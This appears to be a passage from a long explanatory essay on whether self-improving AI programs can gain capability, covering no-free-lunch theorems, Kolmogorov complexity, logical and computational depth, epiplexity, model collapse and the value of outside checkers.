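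The theorem also ignores running time, since it counts only how many points a program checks. A successor that chooses the same points as its parent in a thousandth of the time has the same performance under the theorem. No-free-lunch arguments therefore don't apply to self-improvement that speeds up a program's own calculations, as the optimiser did.

Wolpert and Macready found another exception in 2005. In self-play, where players practise against each other to produce a champion for a later contest, some methods are better than others even on average over all possible games. For example, suppose there are two strategies, A and B, and an opponent has two possible replies. Each of the four pairings is a win or a loss, so there are 16 possible games. A champion has to beat both replies, but a trainer can test only two pairings before choosing it.

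One trainer tests A against both replies, then picks A if it wins twice and B otherwise. Its chosen strategy beats both replies in 7 of the 16 games. Another trainer tests A and B against the same reply and picks a strategy that won, if either did. Its choice beats both replies in only 6 games. The original theorem doesn't apply because success depends on pairings that the trainer never tested, as well as on the results seen. So some rules for choosing modifications are better on average than others when the chosen version must withstand an opponent's best reply. The advantage in this example is small, and most of what people want from a self-improving program isn't a contest of this kind.

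### Assuming that simple patterns are more likely

A more general reply replaces the uniform assumption with a preference for simplicity. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, note that if all histories of the sky's colour were equally likely, a thousand years of blue skies would leave green just as likely as blue tomorrow. They instead use Solomonoff's prior, which favours functions with short programs. With this prior, some learners do better than chance on average, but Lattimore and Hutter call the result "extremely weak" because it covers only cases where the learner has already seen all but a fixed number of the answers.

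The results are better for a learner that adopts the simplest function consistent with its training data, provided the data are well chosen. Suppose the task is to label each four-bit string with its first bit. If the training data are the eight strings that begin with 0, every label is 0. The simplest rule is then "always 0", which is wrong for all eight remaining strings. If coin tosses decide which strings the learner sees, it will probably find the right rule. A self-improving program that tests its successors on only one sort of problem could make the same mistake, even if its preference for simplicity is sound.

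In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue that real data favour simple patterns. A model that predicts labels better than chance can also compress them, if there are enough labels for the space saved to exceed the size of the model. Nearly all uniformly random labels are incompressible, so no model of limited size can predict them better than chance. But Goldblum and colleagues compressed the labels of many real datasets far below their original size. They also turned tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into images in which the positions of the pixels meant nothing, and image-recognition networks trained on these images still did well.

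The models themselves were biased toward simple patterns. OpenAI's GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probability to number sequences that needed longer formulas. Even untrained GPT-2 models with random weights produced repetitive sequences far more often than chance would. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems aren't directly relevant to building real models. Their evidence comes from datasets that people thought worth collecting, so it is stronger evidence about the problems people care about than about every problem a program might face.

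Goldblum and colleagues also calculate that if someone picks the best of 100 million models on a test of 20,000 examples, there is a more than 99% chance that its error rate on new examples will be within 3.4 percentage points of its error rate on the test. The same calculation applies to a program that chooses among 100 million candidate successors, if the candidates were fixed before the test. It requires no preference for simplicity, but it does assume that the new examples come from the same source as the old ones, an assumption that the uniform average over all series of problems rules out.

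Assuming that simple functions are more likely helps less with search than with prediction. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, prove that some search methods beat others under this assumption, but that the average number of evaluations needed to find the maximum still grows in proportion to the number of points. This is because some simple functions are very hard to search. For example, a function that is 1 at one point in a million and 0 everywhere else takes only about 20 bits plus a constant to describe, but finding the 1 takes about 500,000 evaluations on average because the 0s give no clue to where it is. The guaranteed growth may be extremely slow, since the constant of proportionality in the proof can be as small as 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Even so, a simple problem is not enough for a self-improving program. Either its test has to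 give partial credit that guides it towards better programs, or the program has to understand its own code well enough to improve without such hints.

### Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet

In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that some learners are more general than others in any world with patterns, even if none is best in all possible worlds. His example is a coin with an unknown bias. After M heads and N tails, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next flip a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) of landing heads. After a thousand heads in a row, that probability is 1,001/1,002, while a predictor that treats all sequences as equally likely still assigns heads 50%.

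We can compare these predictors by the number of bits each would need to encode the results. For a thousand heads, Laplace's rule needs about 10 bits and the uniform predictor needs 1,000. For a thousand tosses of a fair coin, Laplace's rule needs about four bits more than the uniform predictor on average. A predictor that can learn does worse when the data have no pattern, as the theorem requires, but here the loss is tiny compared with the possible gain.

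Yudkowsky ranks prediction rules by generality. A rule that always gives heads a probability of 73% is accurate only for coins with that bias, whereas Laplace's rule can learn any fixed bias. A person can also notice that a sequence repeats heads, tails, tails, while Laplace's rule would only learn that a third of the results are heads. Solomonoff induction would learn any pattern that a short program generates. Similarly, people can work on the Moon and octopuses can't, because human learning relies on regularities that the Moon shares with the Earth.

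A brain's built-in expectations don't show whether it can revise them, so the brain in an octopus's body could resemble either of two predictors. One always gives heads a 73% chance. The other uses Laplace's rule with 72 heads and 26 tails already counted, so it also starts at 73%, but after 1,000 tosses with only 70 heads it would give 13%. Yudkowsky accepts that any learner needs some experience to get from general assumptions to a particular problem, but points out that no theorem establishes whether this takes three days or three decades.

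The reply succeeds against Chollet's use of the theorem, but it doesn't establish that an intelligence explosion will happen, and Yudkowsky says it isn't meant to. Chollet also argues, without relying on the no-free-lunch theorems, that bottlenecks hold back every self-improving system and that science advances only linearly. In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky cites the exponential growth of the world economy as counterevidence.

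### Where the starting assumptions come from

A preference for simplicity needs a justification too. The observations 4 → 4, 8 → 8 and 11 → 11 fit the function x, but modulo 19 they also fit x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), which maps 0 to 9 instead of 0. The first function looks simpler, but in some programming languages the second would have the shorter program. Critics of Solomonoff induction, including Sterkenburg, reject the claim that it is the ideal standard for learning.

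Ebtekar and colleagues respond by measuring the length of programs on a machine that has access to everything the learner already knows. The second function is then hard to specify before seeing the data, because its formula contains the three observed numbers. They prove that another predictor can beat Solomonoff induction on this machine by at most the extra information about the data in its own code, plus a constant. As in Levin's results, no program can be expected to create such information. The ideal predictor isn't computable, so a real program can still gain from better algorithms and more computing time. But it can't get its first assumptions from data, because it needs some assumptions before it can learn anything from data.

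These assumptions can be very weak. In the evolutionary model, if one creature in a million returns every number unchanged and the rest of the population is uniform, each new number eliminates 18 out of 19 of the others. After six numbers, about 98% of the survivors return every number unchanged, and nearly all survivors will get the seventh right. In a completely uniform population, only one creature in 19¹⁹ returns every number unchanged, and such creatures don't become the majority until all 19 numbers have come up and there is nothing left to predict. The no-free-lunch argument still shows that a self-improving program's gains on new problems depend on structure in the world that its starting assumptions either match or allow it to learn.

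## The reply that computation adds value without adding information

The main reply to the pessimistic case is that most useful improvement consists of finding sooner what a program could have worked out eventually. A string has the same Kolmogorov complexity whether its shortest program finishes in a second or in a billion years, so the bound on a closed program's successors does not account for speed. The no-free-lunch theorems also leave out the time a method takes to choose where to search.

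### The builder argument

An old objection to self-improvement is that a program able to build a more capable program must already be that capable. The most formal version is Yampolskiy's proof by contradiction. The proof assumes unlimited time, so it fails if "can solve" means "can solve by a deadline".

Suppose a program R takes ten hours to solve each problem of some type, but could instead spend a week (168 hours) writing a successor that solves each one in a minute. Once written, the successor can meet a one-hour deadline that R would miss on every problem. Writing it saves time overall if there are at least 17 problems, and for 1,000 problems it cuts the total from 10,000 hours to about 185. Under the builder argument, R and its successor count as equally capable because both would eventually get every answer.

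AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, learns Go and chess by playing against itself. The same source code produces AlphaZero after one game and AlphaZero after 10²⁰ games, apart from the few characters that set the number of games. If the random choices come from a pseudo-random generator, neither version's complexity can exceed that of the source code by more than a few dozen bits. The one-game version could in principle play all the remaining games before making its first move, and would then play just as well as the other version. At a million games a second, those games would take about three million years.

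In the 2008 essay *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky dismisses the builder argument as the claim that Einstein's mother "must have been one heck of a physicist". A planet's whole ecology may be implicit in one self-copying strand of RNA in a tidal pool, but the ecology can still do far more than the strand in any given period.

### A civilisation from 400 bits

Most of Yudkowsky's essay answers the argument from Kolmogorov complexity. He imagines a closed program, 400 bits long, that simulates a universe with unlimited memory and time. Life evolves there, develops science and spreads until a single civilisation spans many galaxies. The program then gives the inhabitants a problem and waits for their answer. The Kolmogorov complexity of this civilisation and everything it has learned is about 400 bits, plus the few needed to specify the moment in the simulation.

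The programmer is far more complex than the civilisation, because specifying one particular human brain takes many more than 400 bits. So is any single inhabitant, just as the Earth alone is more complex than the universe that contains it. Yudkowsky asks whether the complex individual or the simple civilisation is more powerful. If the civilisation is, higher complexity can't be what makes a mind capable.

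Yudkowsky traces the civilisation's mathematical ability to induction. The simulated physics gives rise to natural selection, which keeps whatever works. Selection produces minds that generalise from experience and learn from it how to generalise better. None of these steps requires anything from outside the program.

Yudkowsky also considers a theorem about halting that resembles Legg's theorem on prediction. A program that can decide halting for every program up to some size must have nearly that much complexity itself. This complexity is necessary but not sufficient, since random bits add complexity without adding mathematical knowledge. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a program must take in outside information to solve more problems. Yudkowsky would be astonished if a Turing machine with 500 internal states could settle the halting problem for every machine with 50. Real programs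 are probably so far below the limit that raising it would make no difference.

It is also unclear what an outside source could add to mathematics. A light in the sky might flash correct answers to halting problems, but a mind could use them only if it already trusted the light. A proof written in the sky would be easier to trust, because a mind could check it. However, a closed program with enough memory can write out every possible proof itself, along with its own reaction to each. With unlimited computation, then, outside help with mathematics saves time but supplies nothing the program couldn't have reached alone.

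The civilisation has limits. Yudkowsky expects that no closed mind of this sort could solve the Busy Beaver problem for 100 states, which means finding the longest time that any 100-state Turing machine can run before it halts. He also concedes that a mind running on a laptop might be much more limited in practice. That is a large concession, because every real program has limited computing power. The thought experiment shows that a program of low complexity can have great ability, but not how much ability a realistic amount of computation can produce. Finding that out requires a measure that counts the computation.

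### Logical depth

The physicist Charles Bennett proposed such a measure in 1988 and called it logical depth. In one standard form, the depth of a string x, with an allowance of s bits, is

the least t such that some program shorter than K(x) + s bits outputs x within t steps.

The allowance matters because the shortest program might be slow when another, a few bits longer, is fast. A million zeros are shallow, since a short program prints them at once. A million coin flips are shallow too, even though their complexity is high, because a program that quotes them is about as short as any that prints them. A short program can also generate a chess endgame table, which lists the result of every position with only a few pieces left, because the rules of chess determine the whole table. But the known short programs for this take a very long time.

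*What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (Bennett, 2012) explains depth in terms of history. If the shortest program for an object is its most plausible explanation, then that program's running time is the number of steps in the object's most plausible history. Depth therefore measures work that something must have done. A single molecule of DNA is deep because it contains evidence of a long evolution. Copying adds very little depth, so a flask full of bacteria is hardly deeper than the one bacterium that seeded it.

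Bennett calls an object "ambitious" if it sets off a long computation when a computer runs it. An ambitious object needn't be deep, because it contains no evidence that anyone has done the computation. AlphaZero's source code is ambitious, while the network trained on 10²⁰ games is probably deep. The builder argument doesn't distinguish ambition from depth.

### Why depth grows slowly

Bennett proved a slow-growth law for depth. A fast deterministic process can't turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability. The proof needs a slightly different definition of depth, under which x is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that outputs x in fewer than d steps can be compressed by at least s bits, so every quick explanation of x contains at least s bits of unnecessary assumptions.

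Suppose x is shallow. Then some program p outputs x in fewer than d steps and can't be compressed by s bits or more. Let f be a program that turns x into y in t steps. Running p and then f produces y in about d + t steps. If this joined program could be compressed by s bits plus the length of f plus a constant, its compressed form would be at least s bits shorter than p, with enough room left for the few instructions that recover p from the joined program. So p could be compressed by s bits, which contradicts the assumption. The joined program is therefore a quick explanation of y with few unnecessary assumptions, and y can't be much deeper than x.

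For example, if p runs for a minute and f is 10,000 bits long and runs for an hour, then y could have been produced in about 61 minutes. Any claim that y must have taken a thousand years has a significance of at most about 10,000 + s bits. The same proof covers a process that tosses coins, because a record of the tosses is unlikely to be very compressible. A program might print a deep string of 1,000 bits by guessing blindly, but the chance is only 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ per attempt.

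*Bridging Computational Notions of Depth* (2024) proves the law more directly and uses it to show that the standard unsolvable problems of computability theory are deep. One example is the list of which programs halt. According to *Feasible Depth*, Bennett took the depth of this list as evidence that it is useful.

If a closed program starts out shallow, the law means that the depth of its successors can't be much greater than the number of steps it has run. This limit is far looser than the one on complexity. After 10¹⁸ steps, the program's state will have gained fewer than 100 bits of Kolmogorov complexity, apart from a constant, but its depth could be close to 10¹⁸. Depth can also fall. Bennett describes a simple cellular automaton, a row of cells that change according to a fixed rule, whose state gets deeper at first but is shallow again after an immensely long run, because the evidence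 of its history has decayed into noise.

Depth also differs from usefulness. A program could spend a year on a pointless calculation and end with a deep but worthless result. The optimiser that moved a repeated calculation out of its loop produced a much faster successor in one quick pass, so the successor is useful but shallow relative to the original. Bennett comes closer to usefulness by calling an object "wise" if it is deep and makes a large family of other deep objects quick to compute. A fast lookup table of answers to a hard problem would be wise. Chaitin's number Ω encodes the same answers to the halting problem as the full list, in exponentially less space, but extracting them takes so long that Bennett counts Ω as shallow.

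### Complexity with a deadline

Logical depth fixes the program's length, apart from a small allowance, and measures time. Time-bounded complexity does the opposite. For a limit of t steps,

Kᵗ(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x within t steps }.

Tightening the time limit can raise Kᵗ but never lower it. Suppose an endgame table is eight billion bits long and a program of 10,000 bits generates it in a week. With a limit of a week, the table's time-bounded complexity is at most 10,000 bits. If the limit is just long enough to copy the table, there may be no program much shorter than one that contains the whole table, in which case the complexity is close to eight billion bits.

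Antunes, Fortnow and colleagues, in *Computational Depth*, use this gap as a simpler measure of depth:

depth of x for limit t = Kᵗ(x) − K(x).

It is the number of extra bits that a program needs to meet the deadline. In the example, it is nearly eight billion. For coin flips it is close to zero, because the program that prints them verbatim is already fast.

A counting argument shows that very deep strings exist. There are fewer than 2⁹⁹⁹ programs of up to 998 bits, so within a limit of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps they can print fewer than half of all 1,000-bit strings. Each remaining string has a time-bounded complexity of at least 999 bits. A short program with no time limit can list these strings in order, so any of the first 2⁵⁰⁰ can be specified by its position, which takes about 500 bits. The depth of each of these 2⁵⁰⁰ strings is therefore about 499 bits, minus a small overhead.

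This measure shows what a closed program can gain. Suppose the program starts with only the 10,000-bit generator and runs for a week. Its Kolmogorov complexity hardly changes, and a patient observer could use the generator to work out everything the program has computed. But an observer who needed the table immediately would have to receive almost eight billion bits from the program, so the computation has added a great deal for that observer.

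The slow-growth law is less secure for this second measure. *Low-Depth Witnesses are Easy to Find* (Antunes, Fortnow and colleagues, 2006) shows that no efficient process can increase the computational depth of a string, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard. It also shows that some such assumption is necessary, whereas Bennett's law needs none. The same paper gives a method for satisfying a logical formula whenever at least one solution has a depth that grows only logarithmically with the formula's size. If a program's search for a successor that passes some quick test can be written as such a formula, the hard cases are those in which every passing successor is deeper than that.

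### What a hint is worth

*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) extends these definitions to systems that already hold some information and have a task to do. Sunehag measures description length on one fixed machine but counts work on the system under study, which makes it possible to compare old and new versions of a program. The least work for a task is the smallest amount of computation the system needs to succeed, given the best possible hint of at most λ bits. Depth is the least work when λ is the length of the shortest description of an acceptable answer, plus a small margin.

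Sunehag's example is a search for one secret string of n bits. The system receives a program that accepts only that string, and it can test one candidate at a time. A hint gives the first few bits of the secret, and the system then tests every string that begins with them, in order. In the worst case the secret comes last, and

least work = 2ⁿ⁻λ tests, for hints of up to n bits.

For n = 40, the search without a hint takes 2⁴⁰ tests, or about 1.1 trillion. A 20-bit hint cuts this to 2²⁰, or about a million. At a million tests per second, the hint reduces the time from nearly 13 days to about one second. Each extra bit halves the number of tests, until a 40-bit hint gives the answer and leaves a single test.

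Sunehag defines work-bounded complexity as the length of the shortest hint that lets a system succeed within a given amount of work. With the numbers above, a system that can run a billion tests needs an 11-bit hint, while one that can run only a thousand needs a 31-bit hint, so the task is more complex for the weaker system.

The 20-bit hint contains almost no information in Kolmogorov's sense, because the system could compute it from the program it already has. The hint only saves work, but it saves more than 99.9999% of it. Sunehag points out that these figures apply only to this method of searching. A system that could understand the testing program might find the secret much faster.

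### Keeping the results of earlier work

A self-improving program gets no hints from outside, but it can store hints for its successors. Sunehag calls a stored component work-reducing information if it lowers the least work needed for a task when everything else stays the same. To measure how much work an endgame table saves a chess program, one compares the least work needed with and without the table, for the same position and required quality of play. The work of building the table is counted separately.

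Information that reduces work can also be a method. Suppose each cell in a row contains 0 or 1, and at every step its new value is the sum of its own value and that of its right-hand neighbour, with 1 + 1 counting as 0. To find a cell's value after 1,024 steps, a program that simulates the row has to update cells 524,800 times. But after two steps, a cell's value depends on three starting values, and the middle one has been added twice, so it cancels out and leaves the sum of the outer two. Repeating the argument shows that after four steps, the cell's value is the sum of its own starting value and that of the cell four places to its right. After 1,024 steps, it is the sum of its own starting value and that of the cell 1,024 places to its right. A program that uses this rule only has to move along the row once and add two numbers.

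The rule fits in a program of fixed length and works for every power of two, so the saving grows without limit. Anyone who has the simulator could derive the rule, and so could the simulator's successor if it were good enough at algebra. A measure based only on information can't distinguish a successor that has this rule from a parent that lacks it but could derive it.

Sunehag treats finding such a rule as a task with its own depth, the acquisition depth, which depends on where the system starts. Adapting a trained language model to a new job can take far less work than training one from scratch, because the trained model keeps the results of earlier computation. Similarly, a line of successors can reach designs that would have been very deep for the first program, with each design shallow for the version just before it. It doesn't follow that the successors also get better at finding further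 improvements, which Sunehag calls recursive gain.

Some savings come from making good answers more likely. In another of Sunehag's examples, two versions of a language model can both produce the correct answer, the older with a probability of 1/10 per attempt and the newer with 2/5. To be 90% sure of getting it, the older version needs 22 attempts and the newer needs five. Even if training added no new answers, it cut the number of attempts needed by more than three quarters.

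### Information within a budget

The data-processing inequality raises a similar issue for a program that learns from fixed data. Zenil and colleagues accept the inequality as a ceiling and ask how close to it a limited learner can get. In their example, the data are a row of n zeros with a single 1 at an unknown position, and every position is equally likely. The full row identifies the position, so it contains log₂ n bits about it. A learner that can inspect only b places gains, on average,

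log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) × log₂(n − b) bits.

With n = 1,024, the full row is worth 10 bits. A learner that inspects 512 places finds the 1 half the time and gains all 10 bits. Otherwise, it learns only that the 1 is among the remaining 512, which is worth 1 bit. The average is 5.5 bits. Inspecting 256 places gives an average of about 2.8 bits, and inspecting 1,023 always gives all 10.

The row never changes, and no learner exceeds the ceiling. Zenil and colleagues generalise this to what they call accessible information, the most that any procedure within a given computing budget can extract from the data about some question. A larger budget can raise this quantity, but not above the total information the data contain about the question. The example limits how much of the data a learner reads, not how much it can calculate. Factoring is a purer case of limited computation, since a large number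 completely determines its prime factors, yet finding them can take a great deal of computation.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, go further and say that computation creates information, at least for an observer with limited resources. They start by asking where the information in AlphaZero's network comes from. AlphaZero uses no human games, and both the rules of the game and the learning algorithm are short, so classical theory implies that the large, superhuman network contains very little information.

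Their solution splits what an observer sees into two parts. Among all programs that run within a time limit T and assign probabilities to the possible data, choose the program P that minimises

length of P + average number of bits needed to encode the data using P.

The epiplexity is the length of the best program, and it measures how much structure the observer can learn. The second term, the time-bounded entropy, measures what still looks random to the observer. Coin flips have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because no program does better than a tiny one that treats all strings as equally likely.

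Computation can create apparent randomness. Suppose a pseudo-random generator stretches a secret 256-bit seed into a million bits. The output has a Shannon entropy of at most 256 bits. But Finzi and colleagues prove that if the generator is secure, the output has nearly a million bits of entropy for an observer who lacks the seed and has only polynomial time. The observer can learn almost no structure from the output, so this kind of created information would be no use to a self-improving program.

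Conway's Game of Life illustrates the more useful kind. Simple rules turn cells on and off, and patterns emerge that move and collide in regular ways. An observer with unlimited computing power needs only the rules, but an observer that can't simulate every step does better to learn the types of moving pattern and how they behave. Its best model can therefore be longer than the program that generated the data. A network that learns from such data may contain more structure than its source, as AlphaZero's network appears to.

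Finzi and colleagues prove much less than a reader might expect from these examples. Their result is only that epiplexity can grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length, and the proof depends on the unproved assumption that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. For real data, they rely on estimates from training neural networks, such as the area between a network's loss curve and its final loss. They also warn that epiplexity measures how much structure a model has learned, not whether that structure helps with any particular task.

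### A theorem found in 88 hours

In September 2026, OpenAI's AI agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time under a smooth outside force. According to Sunehag, about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). That is roughly 13 million tokens per agent.

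The theorem follows from the axioms of mathematics. A short program that checks every possible proof in order would eventually find a proof of it, so the complexity of the first proof it finds is hardly more than that of the statement. By that measure, the proof adds almost nothing to the statement. But the program would take far too long for anyone to wait for it to finish. The day after the release, researchers posted a paper in which they used a language model to inspect the computer-checked version of the proof and build a further result on it. They could start from the theorem instead of repeating the search.

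The 130 billion tokens are an upper limit on the least work this system needed, since a different approach might have used far fewer. The figure also excludes the work of training the agents' models, which had already learned from a large body of human mathematics. A proof also does not necessarily make the next problem easier. Days before the announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao argued that such problems matter mainly as a way to develop understanding, and that a solution from a massive autonomous system whose process stays hidden would add almost nothing. In Sunehag's terms, a proof improves people's mathematical abilities only if it gives them ideas or methods that reduce their later work.

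### What computation can't supply

The reply replaces a limit on information with a limit on time, which can be just as severe. If the secret in Sunehag's search has 80 bits instead of 40, a computer that makes a trillion tests per second needs about 38,000 years, and one a thousand times faster still needs 38. Bennett's law rules out a general shortcut, because a shallow program can't reach a deep design without a long computation or extreme luck.

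It is rarely possible to say how much computation a particular design requires. Bennett notes that nobody can exhibit a system that provably generates more depth than some fixed power of the memory it uses. Doing so would require settling the open question of whether problems solvable with a modest amount of memory are also solvable in a modest amount of time. A successor that seems to need a thousand years of computation may have a shortcut that nobody has found, like the rule for the row of cells. So nobody can show that the useful designs are within reach, or use depth to show that they aren't.

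Computation also can't supply facts that the program's contents don't imply. If someone tosses a coin in another room, a closed program can't work out how it landed, and neither can any successor it builds, however long they run. The same is true of the melting point of a new alloy if the program's data and knowledge of physics don't determine it. Levin's inequalities apply in full here, because they concern information about something outside the program.

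Zenil and colleagues distinguish two ways for a system to be open-ended. It can search more deeply or represent problems differently, and so reach new consequences of the evidence it already has, or it can make new measurements, which change the evidence. Scientists alternate between the two, since a calculation often suggests which experiment to do next. A closed program can do only the first. If it starts with the rules of chess, that is enough for it to learn to play superbly. If it starts with a large part of the written web, it can in principle reach any conclusion that follows from comparing documents nobody has read together, but it can't determine the result of an experiment whose outcome those documents leave open.

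## The view that improvement needs an outside standard of correctness

A program that runs for long enough can produce any number of candidate successors, but it still has to identify the better ones. Zenil and colleagues argue that a model trained only to reproduce its own output cannot do this, because nothing in its training favours a better successor over a worse one. A proof checker, an experiment or the rules of a game can provide the missing standard, even without human involvement.

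An early version of the paper drew a stronger conclusion than the short mathematical argument behind this view supports, and other researchers still repeat that conclusion.

### Why a model trained on its own output copies itself

Language models learn mainly by minimising log-loss. If a model gave probability r to the word that actually came next, its loss on that word is −log₂ r bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2 and 3.3 bits for 1/10. Suppose a model produces outputs with probabilities Q, and a successor with probabilities R learns only from those outputs. The successor's average loss is

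−Σ Q(x) log₂ R(x) = H(Q) + D(Q‖R),

where H(Q) is the entropy of Q. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the number of extra bits the successor pays for differing from Q. It is never negative, and it is zero only when R equals Q. The successor can't change H(Q), so it minimises its loss by copying its parent exactly.

For example, suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time but a model estimates 70%. On tosses that the model simulates, a successor that keeps the 70% estimate has an average loss of 0.88 bits, while one with the correct estimate of 90% does worse, at 1.10 bits. On real tosses the ranking reverses, with average losses of 0.64 bits for the first successor and 0.47 bits for the accurate one.

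Adding models doesn't help if they learn only from each other. If one model's estimate is 60% and another's is 80%, and both train on their pooled output, both move to 70% and stay there.

The result assumes unlimited samples, perfect training and a successor able to represent Q exactly. Real training meets none of these conditions, so a real successor will differ somewhat from its parent, but there is no reason to expect the differences to be improvements. The result also covers only training that aims to reproduce the whole output, so it does not apply to a program that selects among its outputs, or edits its own code and times the result.

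### How quickly the share of outside data can shrink

Now let a share aₜ of the training data in round t come from an outside source with the true probabilities P. If training is still perfect, then

Qₜ₊₁ = aₜP + (1 − aₜ)Qₜ.

Subtracting P from both sides shows that each round multiplies the model's error by 1 − aₜ. After t rounds, the initial error has been multiplied by (1 − a₀)(1 − a₁)…(1 − aₜ₋₁).

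Suppose the outside share is 1/(t + 2), so it takes the values 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The product is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × …, which cancels to 1/(t + 1). The error therefore shrinks to zero, even though the outside share does too. If the share is 1/(t + 2)² instead, the factors are 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on, and their product is (t + 2)/(2(t + 1)), which never falls below 1/2. In the coin example, the initial error of 20 percentage points falls to 0.2 points after 99 rounds under the first schedule, but only to 10.1 points under the second.

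In general, unless some round uses only outside data, the error disappears if and only if the shares of outside data add up to infinity. Over 1,000 rounds, the first schedule uses about 6.5 full training sets' worth of outside data and removes 99.9% of the error. The second would use less than two-thirds of one training set even if it ran forever.

In the January 2026 version of their paper, Zenil and colleagues claimed that the outside share has to stay above some fixed level, and called this a "permanent necessity". The schedule 1/(t + 2) is a counterexample, and they withdrew the claim in the later version. They also withdrew the claim that a learner can escape the data-processing inequality by preferring short programs. Chen and colleagues' July 2026 survey still reports the stronger result, that a self-trained model degenerates if the outside share falls towards zero.

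### What small samples do to diversity

The January version was wrong about the general case, but its proof accounted for sampling error, which the equation above leaves out. Each model learns from a limited sample, so chance adds a small error in every round.

To see the effect on its own, suppose there is no outside data and each successor simply adopts the frequencies in a sample of N outputs from its parent. We can measure a model's diversity by the chance that two of its outputs, picked at random, differ. Two outputs of the successor trace back to the same item in the sample with probability 1/N, and then they are identical. Otherwise they differ as often as two outputs of the parent do. Each round therefore multiplies the expected diversity by

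1 − 1/N.

With N = 1,000, about 37% of the original diversity is left after 1,000 rounds. Rare outputs are especially likely to be lost. An output with a frequency of 0.1% has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000, and once absent it can't return.

Averaged over many runs of this process, the frequency of each output stays the same, but in any single run one output eventually takes over. If a model gives a wrong answer 30% of the time, that answer will become the only one in 30% of runs. Larger samples slow this loss of diversity, and doubling the sample size every round, starting from 1,000, preserves about 99.8% of the diversity forever.

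The same way of tracing outputs back shows how much outside data would prevent the loss. Suppose that c of the N examples in each round come from outside, where c is much smaller than N. Pick two outputs of the latest model and follow each one back through the rounds. In any round, the chance that they meet in the same example is 1/N, and the chance that one of them reaches an outside example is about 2c/N. If they meet first, they are identical. If one reaches an outside example first, they differ as often as two outside examples do. In the long run, the model therefore keeps a fraction

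2c/(2c + 1)

of the outside data's diversity. Ten outside examples per round preserve about 95%, and a single one preserves about 67%, whether the training set has a thousand examples or a million.

In this model, diversity depends on the number of outside examples rather than their share, which is why both versions of the paper are partly right. If every training set has 1,000 examples, an outside share of 1/(t + 2) supplies only one outside example every ten rounds by round 10,000. Less than a fifth of the diversity is left by then, so the January conclusion holds. If the training sets grow in proportion to t, the same share supplies a steady number of outside examples, and the diversity survives.

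The first open problem that Chen and colleagues list is how little outside information is enough to sustain improvement. The formula gives the amount that is enough to avoid losing diversity, which is an easier problem. It also describes a model that only counts frequencies, whereas a neural network can assign some probability to outputs absent from its training data.

### Model collapse and keeping old data

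Experiments in 2023 and 2024 made this kind of degeneration widely known as "model collapse". Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, whose main paper appeared in *Nature* in 2024, found that models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models lose rare cases and then degenerate. Many people took this to mean that AI-generated data would ruin future models, or that self-improvement was impossible.

Collapse is expected when each generation's output replaces the data before it. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued in 2024 that a developer can avoid it by keeping the real data and adding the generated data to them.

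The frequency-counting model shows why this works. Start with one batch of N real examples, and in each round add a batch of N outputs to the pool without throwing anything away. When the pool grows from n batches to n + 1, two random picks both come from the new batch with probability 1/(n + 1)². Only then can the new round of sampling reduce their chance of differing, and it does so by a factor of 1 − 1/N. The expected diversity therefore changes by a factor of

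1 − 1/(N(n + 1)²).

These losses shrink so quickly that they total only about 0.645/N over infinitely many rounds. With N = 1,000, the pool always keeps more than 99.9% of its diversity, while replacing the data leaves 37% after 1,000 rounds. However, after those 1,000 rounds the pool is 1,001 times its original size.

A model that avoids collapse hasn't necessarily improved, however. On average, the growing pool keeps the same frequencies as the original real data, including the errors. Chen and colleagues conclude that purely closed loops degrade, but that practical systems don't have to use them. The collapse experiments are therefore good evidence against one careless way of training a successor, but weak evidence about self-improvement in general.

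### What a checker adds

Suppose a model solves a hard mathematics problem in 1% of its attempts, and a proof checker can recognise a correct solution. Out of 10,000 attempts, the checker accepts about 100. A successor trained only on those still minimises its log-loss by copying its training data. Because the data now contain only correct solutions, a perfect copy solves this problem every time. Only the selection of training data has changed, since the training method is the same and the original model still produces all of the text.

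The checker can be part of the program's own text, which makes the system closed in the strict sense, although Zenil and colleagues would not call it closed. Levin's conservation results still apply, so the successor gains no information about anything outside, but it no longer has to make a hundred attempts. The method works only if some attempts succeed. If the model found a solution once in a trillion attempts, the checker would almost certainly reject all 10,000, leaving nothing to learn from.

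Zenil and colleagues compared internal agreement with outside correction using 48 hidden rules, each of which generates a sequence of bits. A program saw the first eight bits of a sequence and searched 11,250 candidate rules for ones that fit. It then received one more bit in each of 14 rounds. In the closed version, the program's current rule supplied the bit. In the other two versions, the hidden rule supplied it, at a random position in one and at the position where the leading candidates disagreed most in the other.

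| Source of each new bit | Accuracy on the next 64 bits | Hidden rules found |
|---|---|---|
| The program's own rule | 53.8% | 2.1% |
| The true rule, random position | 99.0% | 87.5% |
| The true rule, most disputed position | 100% | 100% |

All three versions were consistent with every bit they had accepted, so consistency didn't show which were improving. Choosing the position well also reduced the average time to find the rule from 7.25 rounds to 5.04. A program that gets better at choosing experiments could therefore learn more from each one, which is a possible source of the feedback in Good's argument.

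However, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of an outside standard from the effect of outside data. The true rule supplied new bits of the sequence rather than judging the program's proposals, and 14 bits can distinguish 16,384 possibilities, more than the number of candidate rules. The mathematics problem above better illustrates a standard that supplies no data beyond its verdicts.

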